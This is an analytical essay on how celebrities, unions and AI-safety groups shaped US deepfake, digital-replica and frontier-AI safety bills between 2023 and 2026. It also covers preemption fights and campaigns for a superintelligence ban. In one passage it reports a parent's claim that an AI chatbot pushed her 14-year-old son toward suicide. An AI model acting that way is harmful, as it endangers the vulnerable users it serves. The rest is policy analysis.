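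On June 18 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), lists 16 senators as sponsors, eight from each party. SAG-AFTRA and the record companies endorsed it, and so did YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI, whose products people had used to make or share replicas. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) also lists the American Medical Association and RAINN, a group that supports victims of sexual violence, among the endorsers. Technology companies have an obvious reason to favor a single federal rule that stops states from writing more of their own, though they may dislike new liability.

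Although the vote was unanimous, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns in committee, and Alex Padilla mentioned the duties the bill would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz, who had supported the bill in committee, objected. "This is the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," Coons protested, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had also become part of stalled talks over a wider deal on state AI laws and children's safety.

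A bill can still pass after one senator objects to it. In 2024 Cruz asked for unanimous consent for TAKE IT DOWN and Senator Cory Booker objected, as the Senate Commerce Committee complained at the time in *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. The Senate passed that bill a few months later. But the NO FAKES Act has less time. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when Donaldson wrote in June, and this Congress ends in early January 2027. If both houses have not passed the bill by then, it lapses, and the sponsors would have to start a fifth time without Tillis, who is retiring.

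### Satire, takedowns and free speech

Cruz argued that the NO FAKES Act could cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-generated pictures and videos that Donald Trump often posts. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. The bill exempts parody, news reporting and criticism, as well as noncommercial work by libraries, archives and universities.

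An exemption protects legitimate material only if the platform applies it before removing the material. A platform that receives a complaint about a realistic video of a politician has to guess whether a court would call it parody. It loses almost nothing by removing a legitimate joke but could owe damages for keeping an illegal replica, so it will tend to remove both. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of replicas. The group had also objected to the 2025 version because it made platforms look for further copies of whatever they took down and let complainants demand the names of anonymous users without a judge first reviewing the case.

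The new objection procedure is the sponsors' main answer to this criticism, and it improves the bill. But it involves a wait of at least 14 days, which is too long to help someone who posts a parody of a candidate a week before an election. The poster must also give a name and address to the person they mocked and visit a notary, which the 1998 copyright law does not require. Many amateurs would probably give up. And since the site only has to start the 14-day wait if it "opts" to restore the material, even a correct objection might achieve nothing.

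The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Fact Check* (2026) addresses the wider claim that the bill would hold back technology. Supporters can reasonably point out that the bill doesn't stop anyone from making voice or video generators for general use, and that several companies that make them support it. This doesn't settle the objection about satire, since those companies may be willing to delete satire their users make.

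Cruz's position is also awkward because his own law, TAKE IT DOWN, has fewer safeguards than NO FAKES, the bill he blocked. TAKE IT DOWN requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours and gives the person who posted them no formal way to object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The best defense of Cruz is that his law applies only to intimate images, and hardly anyone needs to publish those without consent to make a political point. Lawful speech that uses realistic copies of famous people is much more common, so a wrongful removal is more likely under NO FAKES.

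Because the sponsors chose to create a property right in a voice, a singer could sue the website as well as the person who posted the fake. Section 230, which defeated California's AB 2655, does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims. Making platforms liable is a sensible way to enforce the right, but it is also why the critics worry more about this bill than about a ban aimed at individual users.

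### Which came first, the scandal or the bill?

If the famous cases caused these laws, sponsors should have started work after the scandals and cited them. The dates and the people whom sponsors put forward are easiest to compare side by side:

| Bill | First made public | Whom supporters put forward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act (federal) | December 2022 | Francesca Mani, later also Swift | Did not pass |
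| NO FAKES Act (federal) | October 2023 | Musicians and actors, and later Swift | Blocked on the Senate floor, September 2026 |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | January 10, 2024 | Country singers, Elvis Presley | Law, March 2024 |
| AB 1836 (California) | January 2024 | Dead performers and their families | Law, September 2024 |
| DEFIANCE Act (federal) | January 30, 2024 | Swift, later Paris Hilton | Passed the Senate twice |
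| AB 2602 (California) | February 2024 | SAG-AFTRA members | Law, September 2024 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | June 2024 | Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani | Law, May 2025 |

The Swift images are the clearest cause of the DEFIANCE Act, or at least of its timing. The senators may have had a draft ready, since they probably could not have written a bipartisan bill from nothing in six days. But a scandal can also do little for a bill. Representative Joe Morelle had introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act twice before the Swift images appeared, and already had Mani's support. When the images spread, he cited Swift and reporters wrote about his bill, but it still didn't pass.

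Within days, Missouri State Representative Adam Schwadron introduced a "Taylor Swift Act" on sexual deepfakes, but it did not become law that year.

State legislators had also begun to act before the Swift scandal. On January 25, 2024, the day after the images spread on X, NBC News published *States turn their attention to regulating AI and deepfakes as 2024 kicks off*. Many legislatures start work in early January, and members often file bills weeks ahead, so part of that year's surge in bills predated the images. The biggest jump in the number of states with a sexual deepfake law, from 32 to 45, came in the first half of 2025, a year or more after the images spread. Some of that delay is procedural, because a few legislatures, including those of Texas and Montana, meet only in odd-numbered years. But the delay also coincided with the spread of fake nudes in schools and with Melania Trump's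 campaign.

The scandal may still have affected the number of bills. Legislators copied each other's work, and a widely known case made it easier to introduce a subject few people had followed. A careful test would compare the number of bills filed in the three weeks before January 24 with the number filed in the three weeks after, in states whose filing deadlines fell later. The fake calls in Biden's voice would still confound the result for bills on election deepfakes, but would matter much less for bills on sexual deepfakes.

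Sponsors sometimes invoked famous and unknown victims together. In June 2026 Coons said that everyone deserved the right to their own voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Sponsors can use a celebrity example to get a bill noticed and a child's to counter the suspicion that Congress is doing rich people a favor. Cruz presented TAKE IT DOWN from the start as a way to protect teenagers, although he could easily have used Swift's name.

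### Did celebrity support help bills pass?

The seven bills in the table don't clearly show whether laws followed the famous cases. Three of the four that performers pushed became law, but all three were in Tennessee and California, where the entertainment industry is a major employer with long-standing ties to legislators. In Congress, performers have lobbied for NO FAKES for three years without success, while a bill built around two teenagers' cases became law within a year. The comparison is also biased, because reporters and lawyers write mostly about bills that pass or come close, so a performer's bill that died in a state committee would not appear in the table.

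A bill's subject may explain whether it passes better than the fame of the cases behind it. According to DU CAID, a tracker of AI bills at the University of Denver, a group of about 40 deepfake bills had above-average success. In these bills the harm is concrete, the victims are identifiable, and older laws on harassment or obscenity offer a model. Broader bills on fraud, defamation and commercial impersonation pass less often. TAKE IT DOWN fits the successful group, while NO FAKES resembles the broader bills because it covers every kind of realistic copy and so gives more people a reason to object.

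Most of the data needed to answer the question properly exist. Ballotpedia tags each bill by subject, penalty and type of sponsor, but not by who supported it. Someone would have to read the hearing records for several hundred bills, mark those for which a performer or performers' union testified, and check whether they succeeded more often than other bills on the same subject in the same state.

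## When did actors and artists campaign about catastrophic risk?

Most bills that performers promoted concerned copies of their voices and faces. But in September 2024, more than 125 people from film, television and music asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a bill about the risk of an AI system helping to cause a mass disaster. He vetoed it five days later.

Some of the same people have since backed a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Groups mainly concerned with catastrophic risk have also campaigned against deepfakes, one of the performers' own issues.

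### What SB 1047 asked of AI companies

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that were trained with more than a set amount of computing power at a cost of more than $100 million, which in practice meant the next generation of systems from the largest companies.

A company planning to train such a model would have had to test it, protect it from theft, keep a way to shut it down, and share its safety plan with the state's attorney general. The company could have chosen its own safeguards against disasters such as a pandemic or a severe cyberattack. If a model under its direct control caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held the company liable. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and created a state board to oversee the most advanced models.

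AI researchers and companies disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, supported it. After legislators amended the bill in response to Anthropic's complaints, the company wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and opponents warned that it could drive companies out of California and hurt developers who build on openly published models. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto. Legislators passed the bill by large majorities in late August, before most of the performers' lobbying, which could therefore only influence the governor.

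### What the union and the celebrities said

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September, and The Verge published the letter in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*. The union described the bill's safeguards against attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It said it knew AI's dangers "all too well" because people had made sexual deepfakes of its members and stolen their likenesses. The bill did not directly address those harms.

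The National Organization for Women, which had previously supported bans on sexual deepfakes, also backed SB 1047. Its president told The Verge that the bill was part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Fighting an immediate harm seems to have led both organizations to see a bill on catastrophic risk as the next step.

The celebrities' letter, from a group called Artists for Safe AI, followed on September 24. The signers included the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, the actors Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Mark Hamill, and the television producer Shonda Rhimes. SAG-AFTRA's president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board signed too. The signers thanked Newsom for the replica laws he had signed the week before, and wrote that this bill was "not about protecting artists" but for everyone, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out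 in force for California's AI safety bill*. They cited a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had warned that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons.

The letter gave catastrophe as its reason, but individual supporters' reasons varied. The comedian Adam Conover, in a video backing the bill, dismissed most talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing" and blamed billionaires for taking real risks. Jason George, an actor on *Grey's Anatomy* who had helped negotiate the 2023 contract, said he wasn't afraid of AI but wanted guardrails, and called actors "the canaries in the coal mine". The director Adam McKay attacked large companies that operate with little oversight. The three shared a distrust of the industry more than a forecast about AI.

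### Whose idea was it?

Someone in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the letter. But the organizations sponsoring the bill had also been recruiting famous supporters. On their campaign page, Safe Secure AI's *Help spread the word!*, they asked influencers to record short videos and offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on their recordings. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members posted in support before the letter appeared.

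One sponsor of the bill was the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Fortune (2024) reported that the center's main funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI an existential risk. Critics used such ties to portray the bill as the project of a small ideological group.

The two accounts of who was behind the campaign are compatible. Specialists wrote the policy and helped distribute the message, while some performers became convinced enough to write their own messages. Sean Astin, who played Sam in *The Lord of the Rings* and had recently earned a degree in public administration, published a detailed personal letter. The Center for AI Safety would not have scripted Conover's remark about the robot uprising.

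### Newsom's reasons for the veto

A week before the letter, Newsom had told an audience at a technology conference that he wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he said. He also wanted California to keep its dominance in AI.

Newsom (2024) made two main objections in the veto message of September 29. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored how people used a system, so strict rules would apply to the "most basic functions" of a large model. Newsom still wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

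The first objection is a better argument for covering more models than for covering none. Training cost is a crude measure of danger, but the most expensive models are the most likely to develop abilities nobody has seen before. The second objection makes sense for a hiring tool, which is riskier than the same software used to write birthday cards. It works less well for biological weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever people can use it, including through an ordinary chatbot.

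In *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, an essay in TIME, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that they came to the subject because AI threatened their livelihoods as actors, then read more and found risks "even more alarming" than lost work. They quoted the extinction statement and told readers to follow the money. They were unfair to Newsom in writing that he had claimed the harms in question were not based in "science and fact", because he had used those words to describe the kind of risk management he wanted.

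Their essay is perhaps the clearest public account of a creative worker moving from worry about job losses to worry about catastrophic risk. It shows that the amplification hypothesis is true of at least two people, but not how many other actors read about job losses and never went on to consider catastrophic risk.

### Why the replica bills won and SB 1047 lost

The celebrities' contact told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great publicity so that people would think he had dealt with AI. Others still trusted him.

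The veto message gives this suspicion some support. Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days, so the bills that performers had sponsored helped him defend the veto. This is the strongest sign of diversion in the episode, but nothing suggests that he would have signed SB 1047 without the replica bills. He had already said that he worried about the bill's effect on the AI industry.

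SAG-AFTRA had sponsored the replica bills and could point to members who had already been harmed. It was one of many supporters of SB 1047, which addressed harms that had not yet happened. The replica bills mostly bound studios and other employers of performers, and the studios had already accepted similar terms in the 2023 contract. SB 1047 bound the largest AI companies and drew more industry opposition than any other AI bill on Newsom's desk.

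Opposition to SB 1047 probably contributed more to its defeat than its subject, catastrophic risk, since California enacted a narrower law on the same subject a year later. Creative workers also lost when they sought concessions for themselves from AI developers, as British musicians did over training data. They have generally won when the burden fell on someone other than an AI company, although the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which binds large platforms, is an exception.

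The signers had some personal influence with Newsom. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and several others had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. "We voted for you," they reminded him. *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), a Los Angeles Times article, reports that Newsom told the paper a decision like this depended on how persuasive the last caller was. The celebrities were competing with technology companies that could threaten to leave the state, and with Pelosi, who had urged a veto.

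### A ban on superintelligence, and other causes

Creative workers joined several broader campaigns over the next two years. Few of them were about catastrophe alone:

| Campaign | Mass harm or loss of control | Creative work and jobs | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | The only subject | Lost work appears in the press release | In one actor's comment |
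| Creators Coalition on AI, December 2025 | Not among its four issues | The main subject | Not among its four issues |
| *The AI Doc*, released March 2026 | A main subject | One producer's worry | Both directors were expecting a child |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, off switches | Warns that AI will replace people as creators and in most jobs | Several principles |
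| Team Human pledge, autumn 2026 | The subject of the pledge | On the campaign's website | On the campaign's website |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote and circulated the Statement on Superintelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. The artists who signed included Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am and the actors Natasha Lyonne, Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Bush had also joined the silent album protest over training data.

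The institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collected the signers' reasons. Fry said superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control." Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said this kind of AI was what technology companies meant by superintelligence.

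Gordon-Levitt described a different danger from the one the institute meant. A chatbot can harm a child without being smarter than every human, and companies could still sell it under a ban on superintelligence. He may have been translating an abstract danger into one that parents recognize, or he may have cared more about the children. Either way, his signature adds to the number of people demanding the ban but is little evidence of how many of them fear extinction.

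The famous names affected how reporters presented the story. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Harry first, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put celebrities ahead of the scientists. Harry is neither an artist nor an AI expert, so fame alone was enough to lead a headline. The number of signatures grew from more than 700 at the launch to nearly 65,000 by the time of a later institute newsletter, but nobody can say how many people signed because of a celebrity.

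### Joseph Gordon-Levitt's changing emphasis

Gordon-Levitt has supported more of these campaigns than any other actor. In the 2024 essay with Ruffalo, he cited the possibility of extinction in arguing for a law. Two months after signing the superintelligence statement, he helped launch the Creators Coalition on AI, a Hollywood group with more than 500 initial supporters. There he said the threat was "unethical business practices", not the technology, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The coalition's four issues are consent and pay for training data, protecting jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and preserving human creativity (The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*).

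At a TIME dinner in September 2026, Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that AI companies were operating in a way that meant "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *'The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down'*). By October he was a United Nations advocate for digital technology that serves people. In a New York Times interview about the role, he spoke of the decline of democracy and empathy, and of companies that hoped to take over the whole economy (Piwoński, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt ostrzega przed zagrożeniami związanymi z AI*). He also said that companies were training models to "hijack your intimacy" (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). Just before this, he had argued on Instagram that Tilly Norwood was not an actor.

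His emphasis has moved from disasters to the companies and their effects on people's minds and work, though he still endorsed a declaration in March 2026 that calls for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who first heard of him in October would have learned about chatbots and corporate power, and might not have guessed that he once lobbied for a law against AI-assisted pandemics.

### The filmmakers and the declaration

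Gordon-Levitt has credited the director Daniel Kwan with starting the Creators Coalition. Kwan was also producing *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. Daniel Roher, one of the film's directors, interviews AI executives and their critics while he waits for his first child to be born. In his interview, Sam Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a child in March (Silverstein, 2026, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*).

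The idea came from a warning about AI rather than a dispute over pay or copying. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview published by the distributor, Focus Features, Kwan said that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted him the week after his film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven Oscars in 2023. They told him that the technology was coming fast. He later spoke with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, and concluded that nobody responsible was in charge. The other producers had their own concerns. Jonathan Wang worried about the environment and society, and was disturbed when an AI tool gave him a fight scene starring the martial arts actor Donnie Yen, whom he had not asked for.

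Kwan and Wang worked on both subjects at once but mostly kept them apart. In the coalition they discussed consent and jobs with their colleagues, and in the film they asked the public what the race to build AI might lead to. Separating the subjects made sense, because a studio can agree to pay for training data but can't do much about superintelligence. Their coalition work didn't stop them from finishing the film, which is weak evidence against the idea that attention to one subject diverts it from the other.

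The Pro-Human AI Declaration combined the subjects. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited about 90 people to a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, according to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. Union officials, church leaders and allies of Donald Trump attended, and the institute deliberately excluded the AI industry. The meeting produced 33 principles, which Bannon, Nader, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and Bengio endorsed.

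*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it, and for off switches on powerful systems. It also opposes AI monopolies and legal personhood for AI, and would bar companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots. SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, as did the union's general counsel, the actresses Frances Fisher and Alyson Stoner, and Ed Newton-Rex, who had organized the silent album. None of its principles mentions copyright or digital replicas; the closest is a right to delete one's personal data from training sets. As with SB 1047, the union backed a text about problems that affect everyone, with little about performers' particular concerns.

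Weingarten told Nguyen why groups might accept a joint set of demands. Her teachers' union could raise child safety by itself, but lawmakers would be more nervous if several unions and religious organizations made demands together. Anyone who endorsed the child protections also had to accept the ban on superintelligence, so it is hard to know what any endorser cared about most.

### Insiders and hired messengers in 2026

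The biggest alarm of autumn 2026 started with a researcher, not a celebrity. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts drew 24 million views, and other researchers at leading companies added their own warnings (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Coxon had almost no fame, but his experience inside an AI company seems to have mattered more on this subject.

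Safety organizations have invested in messengers with large audiences. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000. The article also reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by online creators. ControlAI sponsored an episode of a science channel run by Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known educators. Green told the newspaper that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he said he took the argument seriously.

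The Team Human pledge uses creators more openly. Popular video makers, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, ask their followers to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's website, *#TeamHuman*, warns that AI could be the last thing that happens to humanity, then asks how many artists must compete with copies of themselves and how many children will grow up shaped by algorithms. People can sign out of anger about any of these, but lawmakers will receive their signatures as support for a slowdown.

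### Safety groups that campaigned on deepfakes

This borrowing of issues began earlier, when people concerned about catastrophic risk took up deepfakes. On February 21, 2024, four weeks after the sexual images of Taylor Swift spread, hundreds of people published an open letter titled "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had written about extinction risk, organized it, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Early signers included Bengio, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who is a major donor to groups working on catastrophic risk, and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Child safety experts and some celebrities also signed.

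The signers wanted governments to criminalize deepfake child pornography, punish people who knowingly make or spread harmful deepfakes, and require developers to prevent their products from being used for such material (Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024)). The last demand would interest someone worried about catastrophe. If a company is legally responsible for a fake nude that its software produced, legislators may find it easier to hold a company responsible for a pathogen that its software helped create. The demand also makes sense without that worry, because the software's developers could be identified, while the people who made the Swift images were anonymous.

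ControlAI ran its own campaign against deepfakes around this time. On its web page, the group told visitors that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake of them from one photograph or ten seconds of audio, and that criminals used deepfakes for sexual abuse and fraud. The group started with several short campaigns, including this one, one on the 2023 British summit on AI safety and one on the European Union's AI Act.

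The campaign later caused a bitter argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear AI catastrophe write. One critic said that the campaign's page exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics and relied on mood instead of arguments. He suspected that ControlAI mainly wanted to slow AI down and did not really think deepfakes were so terrible. Leaving extinction risk aside, he thought the harm from heavily regulating AI to stop deepfakes would far outweigh the benefit. Another critic was glad that the group had moved on, arguing that people who campaign on current harms for strategic reasons often end up scaremongering.

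ControlAI's defender denied that the page had misled anyone. He argued that fakes make identity theft and fraud much easier, that most people consider sexual deepfakes abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk, and that the detailed case was in a separate report. He also asked the critic to name the statements that overstated the danger and to present the cost-benefit argument that the critic had offered but not yet made.

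The facts listed on the page favor the defender. Francesca Mani's classmates did not need technical skill, and the victims of Grok were mostly unknown women. The charge of exaggeration is harder to settle because it depends on which statistics the group chose and which it left out. Motive is a separate question, because a campaign can be accurate about deepfakes and still mislead people about why an organization cares.

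Leaving out the fear of extinction matters more to some audiences than to others. It makes no difference to a victim who wants a fake removed. A legislator deciding how much to restrict software developers has more reason to ask about it, because a group that would welcome slower AI for other reasons may see a strict rule's burden on developers as a benefit. Mentioning both worries would have dealt with this, but it would have sounded stranger to people who had come because of Taylor Swift.

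ControlAI now talks about extinction directly. In an argument on LessWrong, a defender of the group complained that other organizations stay quiet about it. He said that people who work on AI policy and believe AI could kill everyone are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. His critics replied that he was accusing people of bad faith for choosing gradual measures, such as better testing of models, that might work better than a campaign to ban superintelligence.

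## Did creators' influence protect or weaken state laws on dangerous AI?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York enacted narrower laws on catastrophic AI risk. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Musicians and actors helped defeat the first attempt. A year later, the White House was negotiating a deal that would have given performers the federal law they wanted and taken away some of the states' power over AI.

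### How one clause can reach both kinds of law

Preemption is when a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt narrowly, for example by setting a national rule on digital replicas and barring states from writing their own. It can also bar states from enforcing any law that regulates AI systems. That broad version could block laws that otherwise have little in common, such as the part of Tennessee's ELVIS Act that makes people liable for offering voice-cloning software and a California rule that AI companies must report dangerous failures.

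Performers have more to lose than novelists from a federal clause that overrides state AI laws. An author could still sue an AI company for copyright infringement, because copyright is federal law. A singer's right to control her own voice comes mainly from state law, and she has little federal protection until Congress passes something like the NO FAKES Act.

### The safety laws at stake

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its main requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.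 SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 did because it mostly makes companies disclose how they manage the danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but stricter in places. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a third such bill, SB 315, which also requires outside audits.

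### How the ten-year ban failed

The first attempt at preemption came before any of these laws existed. At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI rules. Sam Altman told him it was hard to imagine OpenAI complying with 50 different sets of regulation. On May 22 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

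More than 30 unions and music organizations, including SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, objected the next day by signing the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Their letter to the Senate's leaders said the ban would endanger state laws on deepfakes and disclosure of training data. It also said Congress normally sets a minimum level of federal protection before it overrides the states, and that this bill set none. The letter mentioned public safety, bias and creators' rights, but not catastrophic risk.

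The Senate's June version would have required states to stop regulating AI if they wanted federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, complained that this held $42 billion in broadband funds hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On June 18 she held an online discussion with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of their two states.

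Blackburn had sponsored the NO FAKES Act and wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws, laws like the ELVIS Act and other laws that apply generally. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

That condition could have undone most of the exemption. The ELVIS Act forbids companies to offer certain voice-cloning tools, so it burdens AI systems by design. A company that wanted to sell such a tool in Tennessee could have argued in court that the burden was undue, and the state would have had to defend the law before relying on it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* records that more than 130 organizations made this argument about child safety laws. Americans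 for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, said that even the ELVIS Act was still at risk. The eastern branch of the Writers Guild told people to call their senators and demand that they remove the whole provision.

Blackburn dropped the compromise on Monday night, June 30, about a day after it was made, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the ban. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. After four o'clock on Tuesday morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban.

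The vote makes the ban look more unpopular than it was. Cruz voted to delete it once he had lost, and he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, was another sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, so wanting a federal law for performers evidently didn't commit a senator to defending state laws.

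### How much did Nashville matter?

The best evidence for the music industry's influence is that Cruz wrote an exemption for it. He was trying to win over Senator Blackburn of Tennessee, and he evidently thought protecting the state's musicians was one of her conditions. On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised the states as "the ones that are out there protecting our entertainers". Afterwards, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the record labels, thanked her and Cantwell for protecting artists.

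But the exemption for musicians was already in the text when Blackburn abandoned it. The reason she gave covered everyone the exemptions were supposed to help, and the loudest complaints that weekend came from groups that campaign for children. Megan Garcia, one of the parents lobbying the Senate, says an AI chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban gave companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn had her own reasons to listen to such parents, since she sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors.

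Republican senators also heard objections from their own states. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, organized a letter against the ban from 17 Republican governors, a majority of those in office. Cantwell counted 40 state attorneys general who opposed it, and Blackburn counted 37. These officials objected to losing authority and had little interest in Nashville's music industry. Some would have had to choose between enforcing their laws and bringing broadband to rural areas.

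The arithmetic limits how much any one group can claim. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to delete the ban, its opponents needed four Republicans. Blackburn was one, and Susan Collins of Maine, who cosponsored the amendment according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), was another. Country music can plausibly explain why Blackburn was at the center of the negotiation, and it may have given her a popular reason to resist Cruz, but it can't explain the other votes. My best reading of the record would be

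 that musicians helped to stall the ban for long enough for the other opponents to finish it off.

The safety laws survived largely as a side effect of the defense of state laws against other harms. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), published six days after the vote, Blackburn defended state laws on cloned voices, sexual images and stalking by drone, but did not mention catastrophe. If the ban had passed, any state that took the federal money would have had to give up enforcing laws like SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the vote.

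In the same article, she wrote that states had every right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a privacy law. She objected to overriding the states without passing such laws in exchange.

### The unions change their answer

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they tried to use the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the compromise text they released in December.

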